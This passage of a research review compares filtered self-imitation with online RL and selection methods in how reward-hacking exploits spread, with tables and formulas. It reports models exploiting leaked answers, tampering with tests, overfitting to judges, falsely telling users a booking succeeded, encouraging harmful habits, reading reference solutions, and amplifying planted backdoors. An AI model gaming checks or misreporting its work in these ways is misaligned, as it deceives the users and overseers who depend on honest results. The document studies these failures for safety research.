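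For code, researchers can run accepted programs on held-out tests that played no part in the reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker can reward code that doesn't implement the intended function if it runs only visible tests or accepts printed output as evidence. Held-out tests catch many such programs, but they are also incomplete. They can't distinguish deliberate special-casing from an ordinary bug that the visible tests missed, and the two may spread at different rates. Writing better tests is difficult. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a judging model to assess whether newly written tests blocked known exploits. Of the 61 "yes" verdicts that the researchers could check by running the tests, 30 were wrong.

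Test tampering often leaves traces, such as an edited test file. The exact check in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles covers only overt, single-turn tampering. In larger environments, a suspicious action is not always the reason an answer passed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) used an automated review of coding agents and flagged test tampering in 3.7% of runs and overfitting to visible tests in 30%. The researchers had hardened this environment against exploits, and the flagged runs passed less often than average, at 47% and 52% compared with 60% overall. Some of the tampering had evidently failed. To count exploits, a researcher would need to restore the original tests and see which accepted answers still pass.

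A judging model can label exploits that leave no such evidence, but it may mistake some of them for honest answers. Wang and colleagues sorted answers to their code task into two groups and used GPT-5.3 to label a sample from each. In the more honest group, it labeled 94% to 100% of the sampled answers as honest, while the hint-swap test put the group's honest share at 55% to 59%. Calibrating the judge against known examples helps, but such examples are scarce. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) calibrated its judge against 19 known hacks and 150 labeled runs. If a judge missed the same fraction of exploits under both training methods, its errors would distort the comparison less. But one method might teach the model to write more convincing explanations for its exploits, and the judge would then miss more of them in that run.

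### Leaked answers in mathematics and code

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by online RL on two sets of tasks. The mathematics prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and the coding prompts contained a similar leak. They stopped at an early checkpoint, step 10 for mathematics and step 20 for code, before the model relied entirely on exploits. In one condition, online RL then continued without intervention. In the other, the checkpoint model answered the whole training set, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on a random subset of the answers with correct results.

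They reported accuracy with the correct hint present, which is the acceptance rate p, and "true accuracy", which counts only answers that stay correct when the hint is swapped. Because p includes correct answers that don't depend on the hint, it overstates exploitation. Subtracting true accuracy from p estimates the exploit rate, and dividing that difference by p gives q.

| Task | Model | Accuracy with hint (p) | True accuracy | Exploit rate | q |
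|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checkpoint | 42.0% | 30.5% | 11.5% | 27% |
| Mathematics | After more online RL | 67.9% | 5.7% | 62.2% | 92% |
| Mathematics | After one filtered round | 45.8% | 32.0% | 13.8% | 30% |
| Code | Checkpoint | 49.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% | 60% |
| Code | After more online RL | 81.9% | 16.2% | 65.7% | 80% |
| Code | After one filtered round | 54.6% | 15.9% | 38.7% | 71% |

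The last two columns are calculations, not published results, but they are consistent with the hacked ratios Wang and colleagues reported for the late stages of the RL runs, which were 92% for mathematics and 81% for code.

On mathematics, online RL destroyed most of the model's honest ability, while the filtered round left it about the same. The filtered model's gain of 1.5 points in true accuracy is about seven of the 440 test problems and could be chance. The gap between 32.0% and 5.7% is about 116 problems. Pooling easy and hard tasks can't explain it either, because the number of honest solutions itself fell sharply. After filtering, q rose slightly, from 27% to 30%, which is close to the prediction of no change under an ideal filter.

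The result for code is less favorable to filtering. True accuracy fell to about the same level under both methods (15.9% and 16.2%, a difference of one problem out of 271). Online RL produced many more exploits, but the filtered round also raised the exploit rate by almost nine points. One likely reason for that rise is that exploits already made up 60% of the checkpoint's accepted answers. Another is that honest attempts at these problems usually failed, which favors exploits under filtering, as on the hard tasks in the previous section. If the model had copied the 60:40 mixture exactly, with every exploit passing and honest attempts succeeding no more often than before, q would have risen to about 85%. It rose to 71%.

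### Why the comparison is not a fair race

Online RL had changed the model much more than filtering by the time of the test. It raised the acceptance rate by 26 points on mathematics and 32 on code, compared with 4 and 5 for the filtered round. Dividing the increase in exploits by the increase in acceptance roughly corrects for this difference. On mathematics, online RL added about 2.0 points of exploits for each point of acceptance, compared with 0.6 for filtering. On code, filtering added more, at 1.7 compared with 1.1 for online RL. The filtering figures are very uncertain because they are based on gains of only 14 to 17 test problems, but they suggest that filtering's advantage on code may come mostly from less training.

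The two methods weren't trained equally. One round of filtering drew all its answers from the checkpoint, while online RL kept sampling from a model that was using the hint more and more. The researchers also didn't match the number of samples, the number of updates or how far each model moved. The filtered condition made five passes over its data. It's unclear whether more rounds of filtering would have left q near 30% on mathematics or eventually raised it to the level online RL reached.

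The starting model had already learned to use the leak through online RL, so the experiment compares two ways of continuing to train a model that already exploits it. Filtered self-imitation starting from the original model might have had fewer exploits to copy, or it might have learned to use the leak as quickly as online RL did. For these tasks, the paper tests both methods on only one small model and gives a single result for each condition.

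Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on subsets of accepted answers after trying to remove the exploits with two detection methods. TRACE cuts the model's reasoning short at various points and forces an answer, on the theory that a model using a shortcut will be able to give the answer early. Their own method, GRIFT, calculates how training on each answer would change selected parts of the network, which gives each answer a "gradient fingerprint". It sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and a judging model inspects 16 examples from each to identify the group containing the exploits.

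On mathematics, 88% of the answers that GRIFT kept passed the hint-swap test, compared with 71% for TRACE. After fine-tuning, true accuracy was 37.1% with GRIFT and 35.0% with TRACE, and accuracy with the hint was 45.7% and 47.1%. On code, true accuracy was 23.3% with GRIFT and 15.4% with TRACE, and accuracy with the hint was 32.8% and 67.2%. Calculated as in the table, q on code was 29% after GRIFT and 77% after TRACE. That gap is wider than the one between random filtering (71%) and online RL (80%), so the choice of which answers to accept mattered more than the choice between random filtering and online RL. Models trained by online RL on prompts without leaks did better than even the best filtered models, reaching 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on code.

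### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A further experiment used AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from law school admission tests, and a different model, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The loophole was that the model could pick the right option by guessing or through faulty reasoning, as the prompts contained no leak. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound, and by step 30 it classified 78.3% of responses as hacked.

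Test accuracy was 45.6% at the checkpoint, 44.3% after more online RL and 48.3% after fine-tuning on a random subset of accepted answers. Filtering with TRACE gave 50.4%, and filtering with GRIFT gave 53.5%. The test had only 230 questions, so online RL led to three fewer correct answers and random filtering to six more. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Test accuracy here is also the acceptance rate, so a lucky guess counts as a success. The paper doesn't report how many of the filtered models' correct answers rested on sound reasoning, so q can't be compared.

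Copying a leaked answer works on every question, but guessing among five options works only about a fifth of the time. Guessing therefore helps only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong more than 80% of the time, so the mathematics result may not apply to it.

### Three ways to train a debugger

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on the same repair tasks by filtered self-imitation, by GRPO and by DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one). Each task was to fix a program with a one-line bug, and unit tests checked the fix. The undesired behavior was rewriting code that wasn't broken, which the unit tests don't penalize. This is only loosely an exploit, since a program that passes after a needless rewrite may be correct.

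The researchers measured edit precision, the fraction of changed lines that were needed for the repair. They also gave the models 1,512 correct programs, told them there was a bug, and counted how often the models left the code unchanged. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3.5-4B, then Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
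| None | 36.5% / 41.2% | 35.8% / 43.9% | 15.3 / 13.7 | 30.6% / 36.6% |
| Filtered self-imitation | 41.2% / 47.9% | 39.7% / 50.6% | 10.2 / 7.2 | 34.9% / 41.0% |
| DPO | 51.5% / 56.6% | 40.5% / 52.1% | 8.7 / 7.3 | 30.6% / 41.3% |
| GRPO, unit tests only | 55.1% / 63.9% | 30.0% / 41.7% | 13.8 / 11.9 | 19.3% / 30.7% |
| GRPO, tests and edit quality | 55.3% / 62.5% | 64.9% / 67.7% | 3.0 / 3.0 | 48.0% / 51.6% |

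Of the first three trained methods, GRPO on unit tests alone passed the most tests, but it lowered edit precision and made the models more likely to "fix" correct programs. Compared with the untrained models, filtered self-imitation raised edit precision and made the models less likely to "fix" correct programs, but its gain in tests passed was much smaller than GRPO's. At first sight, this matches Wang and colleagues' mathematics result.

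But the filter used edit quality, which GRPO's reward did not include. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 repairs per task, discarded those that failed the tests, and kept the top two of the rest, ranked by edit precision for the 4B model and by a score combining precision and recall for the 9B model. They also used edit quality to choose the DPO pairs. When edit quality was added to its reward, GRPO edited far more precisely than filtered self-imitation (last row of the table). We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether filtering on unit tests alone would have avoided needless rewriting. Repeating it with a filter that keeps two passing repairs at random would test this with little extra work.

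The two methods had similar sampling budgets. Filtered self-imitation sampled about 84,400 answers from the 4B model and trained on 7,116 of them for two passes, while GRPO sampled about 63,000 over 328 steps. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for filtered self-imitation and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for GRPO. The paper doesn't compare how much each method changed the model.

### Online updates against an exact filter

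Li and colleagues avoided the budget problem by using a task small enough that they could calculate what an ideal filter would do. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The possible answers were the two-digit strings from 00 to 99, so they could compute the exact probability of every answer after every update. The checker accepted both the correct product and a planted wrong answer. Any change in q on a problem therefore measures how far online training departs from an ideal filter.

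The experiments varied how many problems shared the same planted wrong answer, while keeping the number of errors per problem constant. Before RL, q averaged about 12.8%. Online training cut it to 2.5% when each planted answer worked on only one problem. When one planted answer worked on all 64 problems, q ended at 16.0% on average, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. Still, across three training setups, q rose with the number of problems that shared a planted answer at ten of eleven settings, and the exception was a learning rate at which training diverged.

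Shared parameters explain this result. Each problem that accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. To a first approximation, online training favors the exploit when the weighted share of problems that accept it is higher than the model's overall acceptance rate. Problems count for more in this share if the model already tends to produce the exploit on them and if their updates carry over strongly to other problems. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the exploit no longer mattered. The approximate rule also implies that online RL could spread an exploit early in training and suppress it later, as the acceptance rate rises.

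Changing the learning rate could reverse the comparison between online runs and the ideal filter, even with the same tasks and checker. The figures above come from the smallest learning rate that achieved nearly the best reward. At three times that rate, q for the exploit that worked everywhere rose by 60 percentage points on average, and it rose in all ten runs. At ten times that rate, even an exploit that worked on only one problem grew, and accuracy in that condition fell to 27.5%.

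This may help explain the mathematics result of Wang and colleagues. Copying the leaked answer worked on every prompt, and online updates are most likely to favor an exploit under that condition. The answers differed from prompt to prompt, but Li and colleagues argue that the effect depends on whether the model computes them in the same way. On this reading, online RL should be less likely to spread a mistake that happens to pass one task's tests. However, Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on filtered answers. Real fine-tuning also shares parameters across tasks, so it could depart from the ideal filter in similar ways.

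### Partial comparisons

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) used both filtered self-imitation and online RL for competitive programming and varied the quality of the data or tests. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 5,000 answers that had passed the paper's strict tests improved the chance of at least one success in five or ten attempts, but slightly reduced success on single attempts. Fine-tuning on randomly selected answers reduced single-attempt success more. In online RL, the strict tests improved overall performance, while weaker tests from an existing dataset made it worse. Poor checking therefore harmed both methods, but the study didn't measure exploits, and the conditions for the two methods differed too much to compare the size of the harm.

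Other experiments used imitation and online RL one after the other. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the slightly contaminated o4-mini answers described earlier, then trained them by online RL on the same puzzles. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 RL steps and their true performance collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. The models learned the exploit through imitation, and online RL made it more frequent in some of them. However, no model continued with imitation alone for comparison, and the imitated answers came from o4-mini rather than from the models being trained.

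Imitation can make models use exploits more, even without online RL, if the dataset contains enough exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models fine-tuned on examples of exploits generally became more reliable at using other types of exploits that they could already find when prompted to look. The researchers supplied the training exploits, whereas in filtered self-imitation the model has to produce exploits itself before the filter can select them.

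## Exploiting judges and reward models

A test suite doesn't distinguish between passing answers, but a reward model or judging model usually gives each answer a graded score. That score reflects both the answer's quality and the judge's error, so a developer who keeps the top-scoring answer also selects for the judge's mistakes. The simplest form of this selection is best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the highest-scoring one without training. Most comparisons of selection and online RL on reward models use best-of-n rather than filtered self-imitation, so they are only indirect evidence of how filtered self-imitation compares with online RL.

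*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. The fraction of a high score that comes from error then equals the error's share of the variance. If the two variances are equal, the best of 16 answers scores on average 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but only 1.25 of that comes from quality. With 1,000 answers, quality and error each contribute about 2.3. In this case, selecting from more answers still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. In the paper's experiments, however, true quality eventually fell as the score rose, so actual reward models must make worse errors than those in the simple case, such as giving high scores to features that make an answer worse.

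### How far selection moves a model

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), depends only on n:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score below a particular answer. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The distance is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers. With n = 16, it is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. With n = 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, it is 10 nats.

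The formula assumes that no two answers tie. With a pass-or-fail checker, most answers tie, and selection can't move further than the ideal filter, whose distance is log(1/p). That limit is 1.51 nats in the running example, where p = 22%, however many samples the developer draws. A graded score without ties has no such limit, and each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

Filtered self-imitation trains a model to copy best-of-n sampling. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes expert iteration as generating answers by best-of-n on new instructions and then fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model may fall short of this target, or it may apply a habit from the selected answers to prompts where the selection didn't favor it. Repeated rounds also move the target. If each round copied best-of-16 perfectly, two rounds would be equivalent to best-of-256, at a distance of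 4.55 nats from the original model.

Dubois and colleagues implemented best-of-n, expert iteration and PPO with the same kind of reward model. PPO was the most effective of the training methods they studied, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against an OpenAI model from 44% to 55%. A win rate doesn't measure how much each method exploited the reward model.

### Selection and PPO at equal distance

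Gao and colleagues could measure exploitation because they replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the results:

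best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

PPO: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. With both, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls as KL divergence grows, but PPO needs more divergence for both the rise and the fall. Best-of-n therefore tends to have exploited the proxy more at equal KL divergence.

That doesn't make PPO safer, because it also moves much further from the initial policy. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Changes unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence without adding exploits, and a small, targeted change can alter a model's behavior a great deal. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike. PPO at first had a larger gap between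 proxy and gold scores, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated this setup with open models and randomly flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. They trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Either rule stopped the decline in gold score under best-of-n. Under PPO, both rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent it. With a single proxy, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which lowered performance a lot.

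The ensemble may have held up under best-of-n selection because selection put less optimization pressure on it than PPO did. Best-of-n stopped at 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence, while the PPO plots extend to 150. The two figures are calculated differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but by the best-of-n formula, reaching 150 nats would take more than 10^65 samples. These results therefore don't establish that PPO finds errors that selection misses.

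More recent work suggests that the two approaches are close when neither wastes distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested best-of-n and policy tilting, which shifts probability toward answers that the proxy scores highly. For a KL divergence of K and a proxy trained on M comparisons, the gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

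√min(log M, K)

Extra distance helps until K is about log M, but beyond that it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. The same law fitted both best-of-n and tilting. The best policy under a KL penalty is a tilted one (the exponential formula given earlier for graded scores), so tilting represents what online RL would reach if it optimized perfectly. The difference that Gao and colleagues saw at equal distance may therefore come from how PPO optimizes its objective rather than from the objective itself.

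Over-optimization doesn't require online sampling. DPO can train on a fixed set of answer pairs without sampling from the updated model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same over-optimization formula as PPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

### A bias that enters through the reward model

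In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) compared PPO, DPO and best-of-n on the same planted bias. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer about equally often when a prompt contained "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. When tested, the fine-tuned model mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

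The bias then entered the reward model in three steps.

1. The model gave four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. The researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while the reverse was true in just 0.12%.
3. They trained a reward model on these pairs. Nothing in the pairs showed whether an answer had won for its quality or for its keyword.

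Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. Human raters produced a similar imbalance in the pairs (36.05% against 1.31%), so the problem was not specific to GPT-4.1.

On 500 test prompts, PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-n raised it from 20% with one sample to 60% with 16. These answers are exploits only in a loose sense, because the ones containing "AI" really were better on average. The clear error is the extra reward for the word, but best-of-n increased the bias even with four independent reward models that preferred answers without it, other things being equal. This happened because the generating model's answers tended to be better when they contained the word. When the researchers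 removed this difference in quality, best-of-n no longer increased the bias.

### How much of the gap comes from the amount of optimization?

The difference between 60% and 100% may reflect how loosely PPO was constrained, rather than a tendency of training to spread a bias further than selection does. Selecting from 16 samples corresponds to only 1.84 nats, while the researchers ran PPO with a KL penalty of just 0.001, which put almost no limit on it. In matched pairs, the reward model gave answers with "AI" 0.61 more reward on average. By the formula for graded scores, a gap of that size under that penalty would multiply the ratio of biased to unbiased answers by e^610 if optimization ran to completion.

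A second experiment shows how much selection alone can increase biased answers. Hahm and colleagues trained a version of the model without the trigger phrase, and it gave biased answers about half the time on any prompt. The table compares its results with an upper limit calculated by assuming that every prompt has the same starting rate of biased answers and that a biased answer always beats an unbiased one.

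| Samples (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers selected | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Calculated upper limit | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

With no training, best-of-16 came within three points of the 100% that PPO reached in the main experiment. Selection evidently did less in the main experiment because the bias was rare on many prompts, and best-of-n can't return a biased answer if none of the 16 samples is biased. PPO and DPO increased the bias on those prompts too, perhaps by applying stronger selection, or by reinforcing the keyword on some prompts in a way that spread to others through shared parameters. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't compare the methods at equal distance from the starting model.

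DPO trained on pairs sampled from the starting model and still reached 100%, so the bias can take over without repeated sampling from an updated model. If a model had been fine-tuned on the best-of-16 answers, 60% of its initial training data would have contained the keyword, and the bias could have spread to other prompts in the same way. Hahm and colleagues did not train such a model. Their result therefore compares training with selection, and provides little evidence about whether filtered self-imitation would have spread the bias more slowly than PPO.

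### Training on accepted and rejected answers

DPO falls between filtered self-imitation and online RL because it can train on answers from a fixed model but also makes rejected answers less likely. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-4B on its own judgments. The model answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low, and then judged its answers without seeing a reference solution. DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, using 128 problems in each of two rounds.

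The acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the known answer, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge caused the inflation, not DPO.

The 74-point gap between acceptance and accuracy makes the result look more dramatic than q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, does. Based on the published error rates, q rose from about 72% before training to 79% after it. The exploit rate rose from about 51% to 74%, mostly because the model produced fewer answers that its judge rejected. An ideal filter applied to the starting model would have raised the exploit rate to at least about 72%. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that DPO spreads exploits much further than filtering with the same judge.

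Zhou found the same kind of inflation without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself, and hidden unit tests checked whether they were correct. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With the best of 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The size of this effect can't be compared with the self-play result because the task and model were different.

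At least 43% of the accepted programs were wrong with one sample, and at least 67% with 16. Selection can't have changed q on any single problem, because this judge only accepted or rejected programs and Zhou broke ties between accepted ones at random. The increase must therefore come from the pooling effect described in the previous section, and it would also appear in a dataset filtered from these programs with one accepted answer per problem.

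Changing the judge made a larger difference than changing the method. The mathematics judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou told it only to recompute and check, but 1.2% when Zhou required it to write its own answer before assessing the model's. A related judge, which solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when Zhou used it as the training reward. The remedy requires a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems, the remedy reduced the excess from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased the excess for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

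Zhou also repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B. Three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none, although only the random seed differed. Someone comparing methods with one run each could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the methods.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, compared expert iteration with another method, but only in preliminary experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded because users rewarded that answer. In another setting, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement, even when only 2% of users were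 vulnerable in this way.

Williams and colleagues mainly used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. In each round, the current model held a new set of conversations, and they trained it with KTO on those with the highest and lowest feedback. In the expert-iteration version, they fine-tuned only on those with the highest. They say expert iteration led to similar results but seemed to converge more slowly and less reliably, which is why they switched to KTO. They give no figures for this comparison.

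Both versions resampled once per round, so the main difference was whether low-scoring conversations counted against the model. This suggests that removing that penalty delays the exploit but doesn't prevent it. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the model were updated after every small batch, as in PPO or GRPO.

### Exploits that grow during online training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of exploits accumulating against graded judges during an online run, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention, and a judging model decided which criteria the answer met. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76%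 to 83% of criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
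| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of wrong credits rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science under the weak judge. Many of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, did not state the required claim, or merely touched on the right topic. The mix of errors barely changed during training; the model produced more of the same exploits rather than new kinds.

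These percentages cover only the newest credits, not everything the judge accepts, so they are not values of q. They can also rise without the model getting better at exploiting the judge. If the model makes its easy, honest improvements first, errors will account for a larger share of later credits. But in the medical run, the model trained with the weak judge did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

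The study did not test filtered self-imitation. Its results show that exploits can make up a growing share of what a model learns in an online run, but they do not show that filtered self-imitation with the same weak judge would avoid this, especially over repeated rounds.

The strong judge did not completely solve the problem. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Filtering by the same rubrics would also favor such answers.

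### Selection that did not increase exploits

Selection by a judge doesn't always raise the hacked share. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 89 terminal tasks in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, and a stronger model chose the one it judged most likely to make real progress. Only the chosen action ran, and tests at the end decided whether the attempt passed. Selection raised the average pass rate from 73.3% to about 77% for one agent model and from 47.5% to about 54% for the other.

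An automated reviewer with access to the task files, tests and reference solutions then examined all 2,300 passing attempts and found 17 exploits.

| Actions proposed per turn | Passing attempts | Exploits | Hacked share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

None of the selection settings differed significantly from its baseline, but with so few exploits, a moderate increase or decrease would be hard to detect. The reviewer was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two models that had chosen the actions, so the reviewer and that model might miss the same problems.

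Unlike in the other experiments, a judge selected the actions and separate tests checked the result. Fooling the judge therefore did not help an action pass the tests, and selecting actions for progress gave no particular advantage to those that would fool the tests. Most of the 17 exploits took advantage of the environment or the tests. In three attempts, for example, the agent ended a program early to skip the code that would have crashed. On one ambiguous task, however, the judge itself repeatedly picked actions that downloaded the benchmark's repository and read the reference solution.

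In Zhou's experiment, the same judge selected the programs and decided which ones counted as accepted, and its errors accumulated. Filtered self-imitation is similar, because the model learns to satisfy the same checker that selects its answers. The agent experiment used a separate, capable selector, so it shows that such a selector need not add exploits, but it doesn't show that filtering on the final tests would be safe. Fine-tuning on the 1,870 attempts that passed with selection would mean training on 13 exploits.

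## How rare exploits get into the accepted set

A flaw in the checker has no effect on training until the model produces an answer that exploits it. If an exploit has probability h and the developer draws n independent samples, the chance of drawing it at least once is

1 − (1 − h)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−hn)

An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per sample has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 8,000 samples and a 92% chance in 25,600. At 1 in 100,000, the chances are 8% and 23%. An exploit with probability h has a 95% chance of appearing in about 3/h samples. Conversely, if n samples contain no exploits, the true rate is probably below 3/n. A developer who finds none in 1,000 test samples can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and at a rate of 0.3%, a run of 25,600 samples would contain about 77 exploits on average.

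Filtered self-imitation and online RL are equally likely to discover an exploit if they draw the same number of samples from the same model. In practice, the chances are only approximately equal, because online updates on other answers can make the exploit more or less likely before it first appears. The two methods differ more after the exploit is discovered.

### After the first discovery

Suppose the developer draws 25,600 samples in one filtered round and the checker accepts 22% of them. The dataset then holds about 5,600 answers, including two or three exploits. Ideal fine-tuning on this dataset raises the exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,200, but no sample reflects that increase until the next round.

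Online RL could draw the same number of samples, 25,600, over 100 steps of 256. If the updates doubled the exploit's probability every ten steps, the run would produce about 365 exploits on average, and almost 10% of samples would be exploits by the end. The doubling time is an assumption, and the probability might not grow at all.

If an exploit's probability grows exponentially, as under replicator dynamics, halving its starting probability delays it by only a fixed number of steps. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote stories about an ancient forest. The reward included a hidden bonus for using a particular word, which differed between runs. The third column below is calculated from the batch size of 128.

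| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Expected stories with the word in the first batch | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Between "forgotten" and "midnight", each halving of the starting rate added about three steps. At that pace "Tuesday" would have needed about 28 steps, but it took more than 100. A likely reason is that, at its starting rate, about four batches in five would contain no story with "Tuesday", and an update can't directly reinforce a word that isn't in the batch. The word also fits the topic badly, so the model had to write a different sort of story to include it. The starting rates of the three rarest words are very uncertain because they match counts of three,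 two and one in 640 stories.

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare exploits only take longer to learn. That is true of an endless run, but an actual run draws a limited number of samples. The bonus for the word was also added to the ordinary reward, so the model could earn it without giving up an honest solution, which isn't the case for most exploits.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to very occasionally get an answer from an outside source instead of working it out. After fine-tuning, this behavior was almost undetectable, occurring in 0–0.2% of cases. RL with clean data and an ordinary reward for correct answers then raised the rate to 40–98% on the training tasks and 13–30% on unfamiliar questions. The outside source was more reliable than the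 models' own attempts, so using it earned more reward.

In one Qwen run, the paper reports an exploit rate of exactly zero for the first 144 steps, then a sharp rise to nearly 100% by step 300. At 64 samples per step, those 144 steps produced about 9,200 samples, in which a behavior with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would have a 60% chance of appearing at least once. A few exploits must have occurred before step 144, because the paper's analysis shows them receiving an advantage from about step 80. A developer who checked the model before RL, or even 100 steps in, could easily have seen nothing wrong.

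Amplification did not always happen. A second Qwen model, which Lai and colleagues had fine-tuned on a smaller proportion of such examples, did not pick up the behavior in 600 steps. They also expect RL not to affect behaviors unrelated to the reward and to suppress those that lower it.

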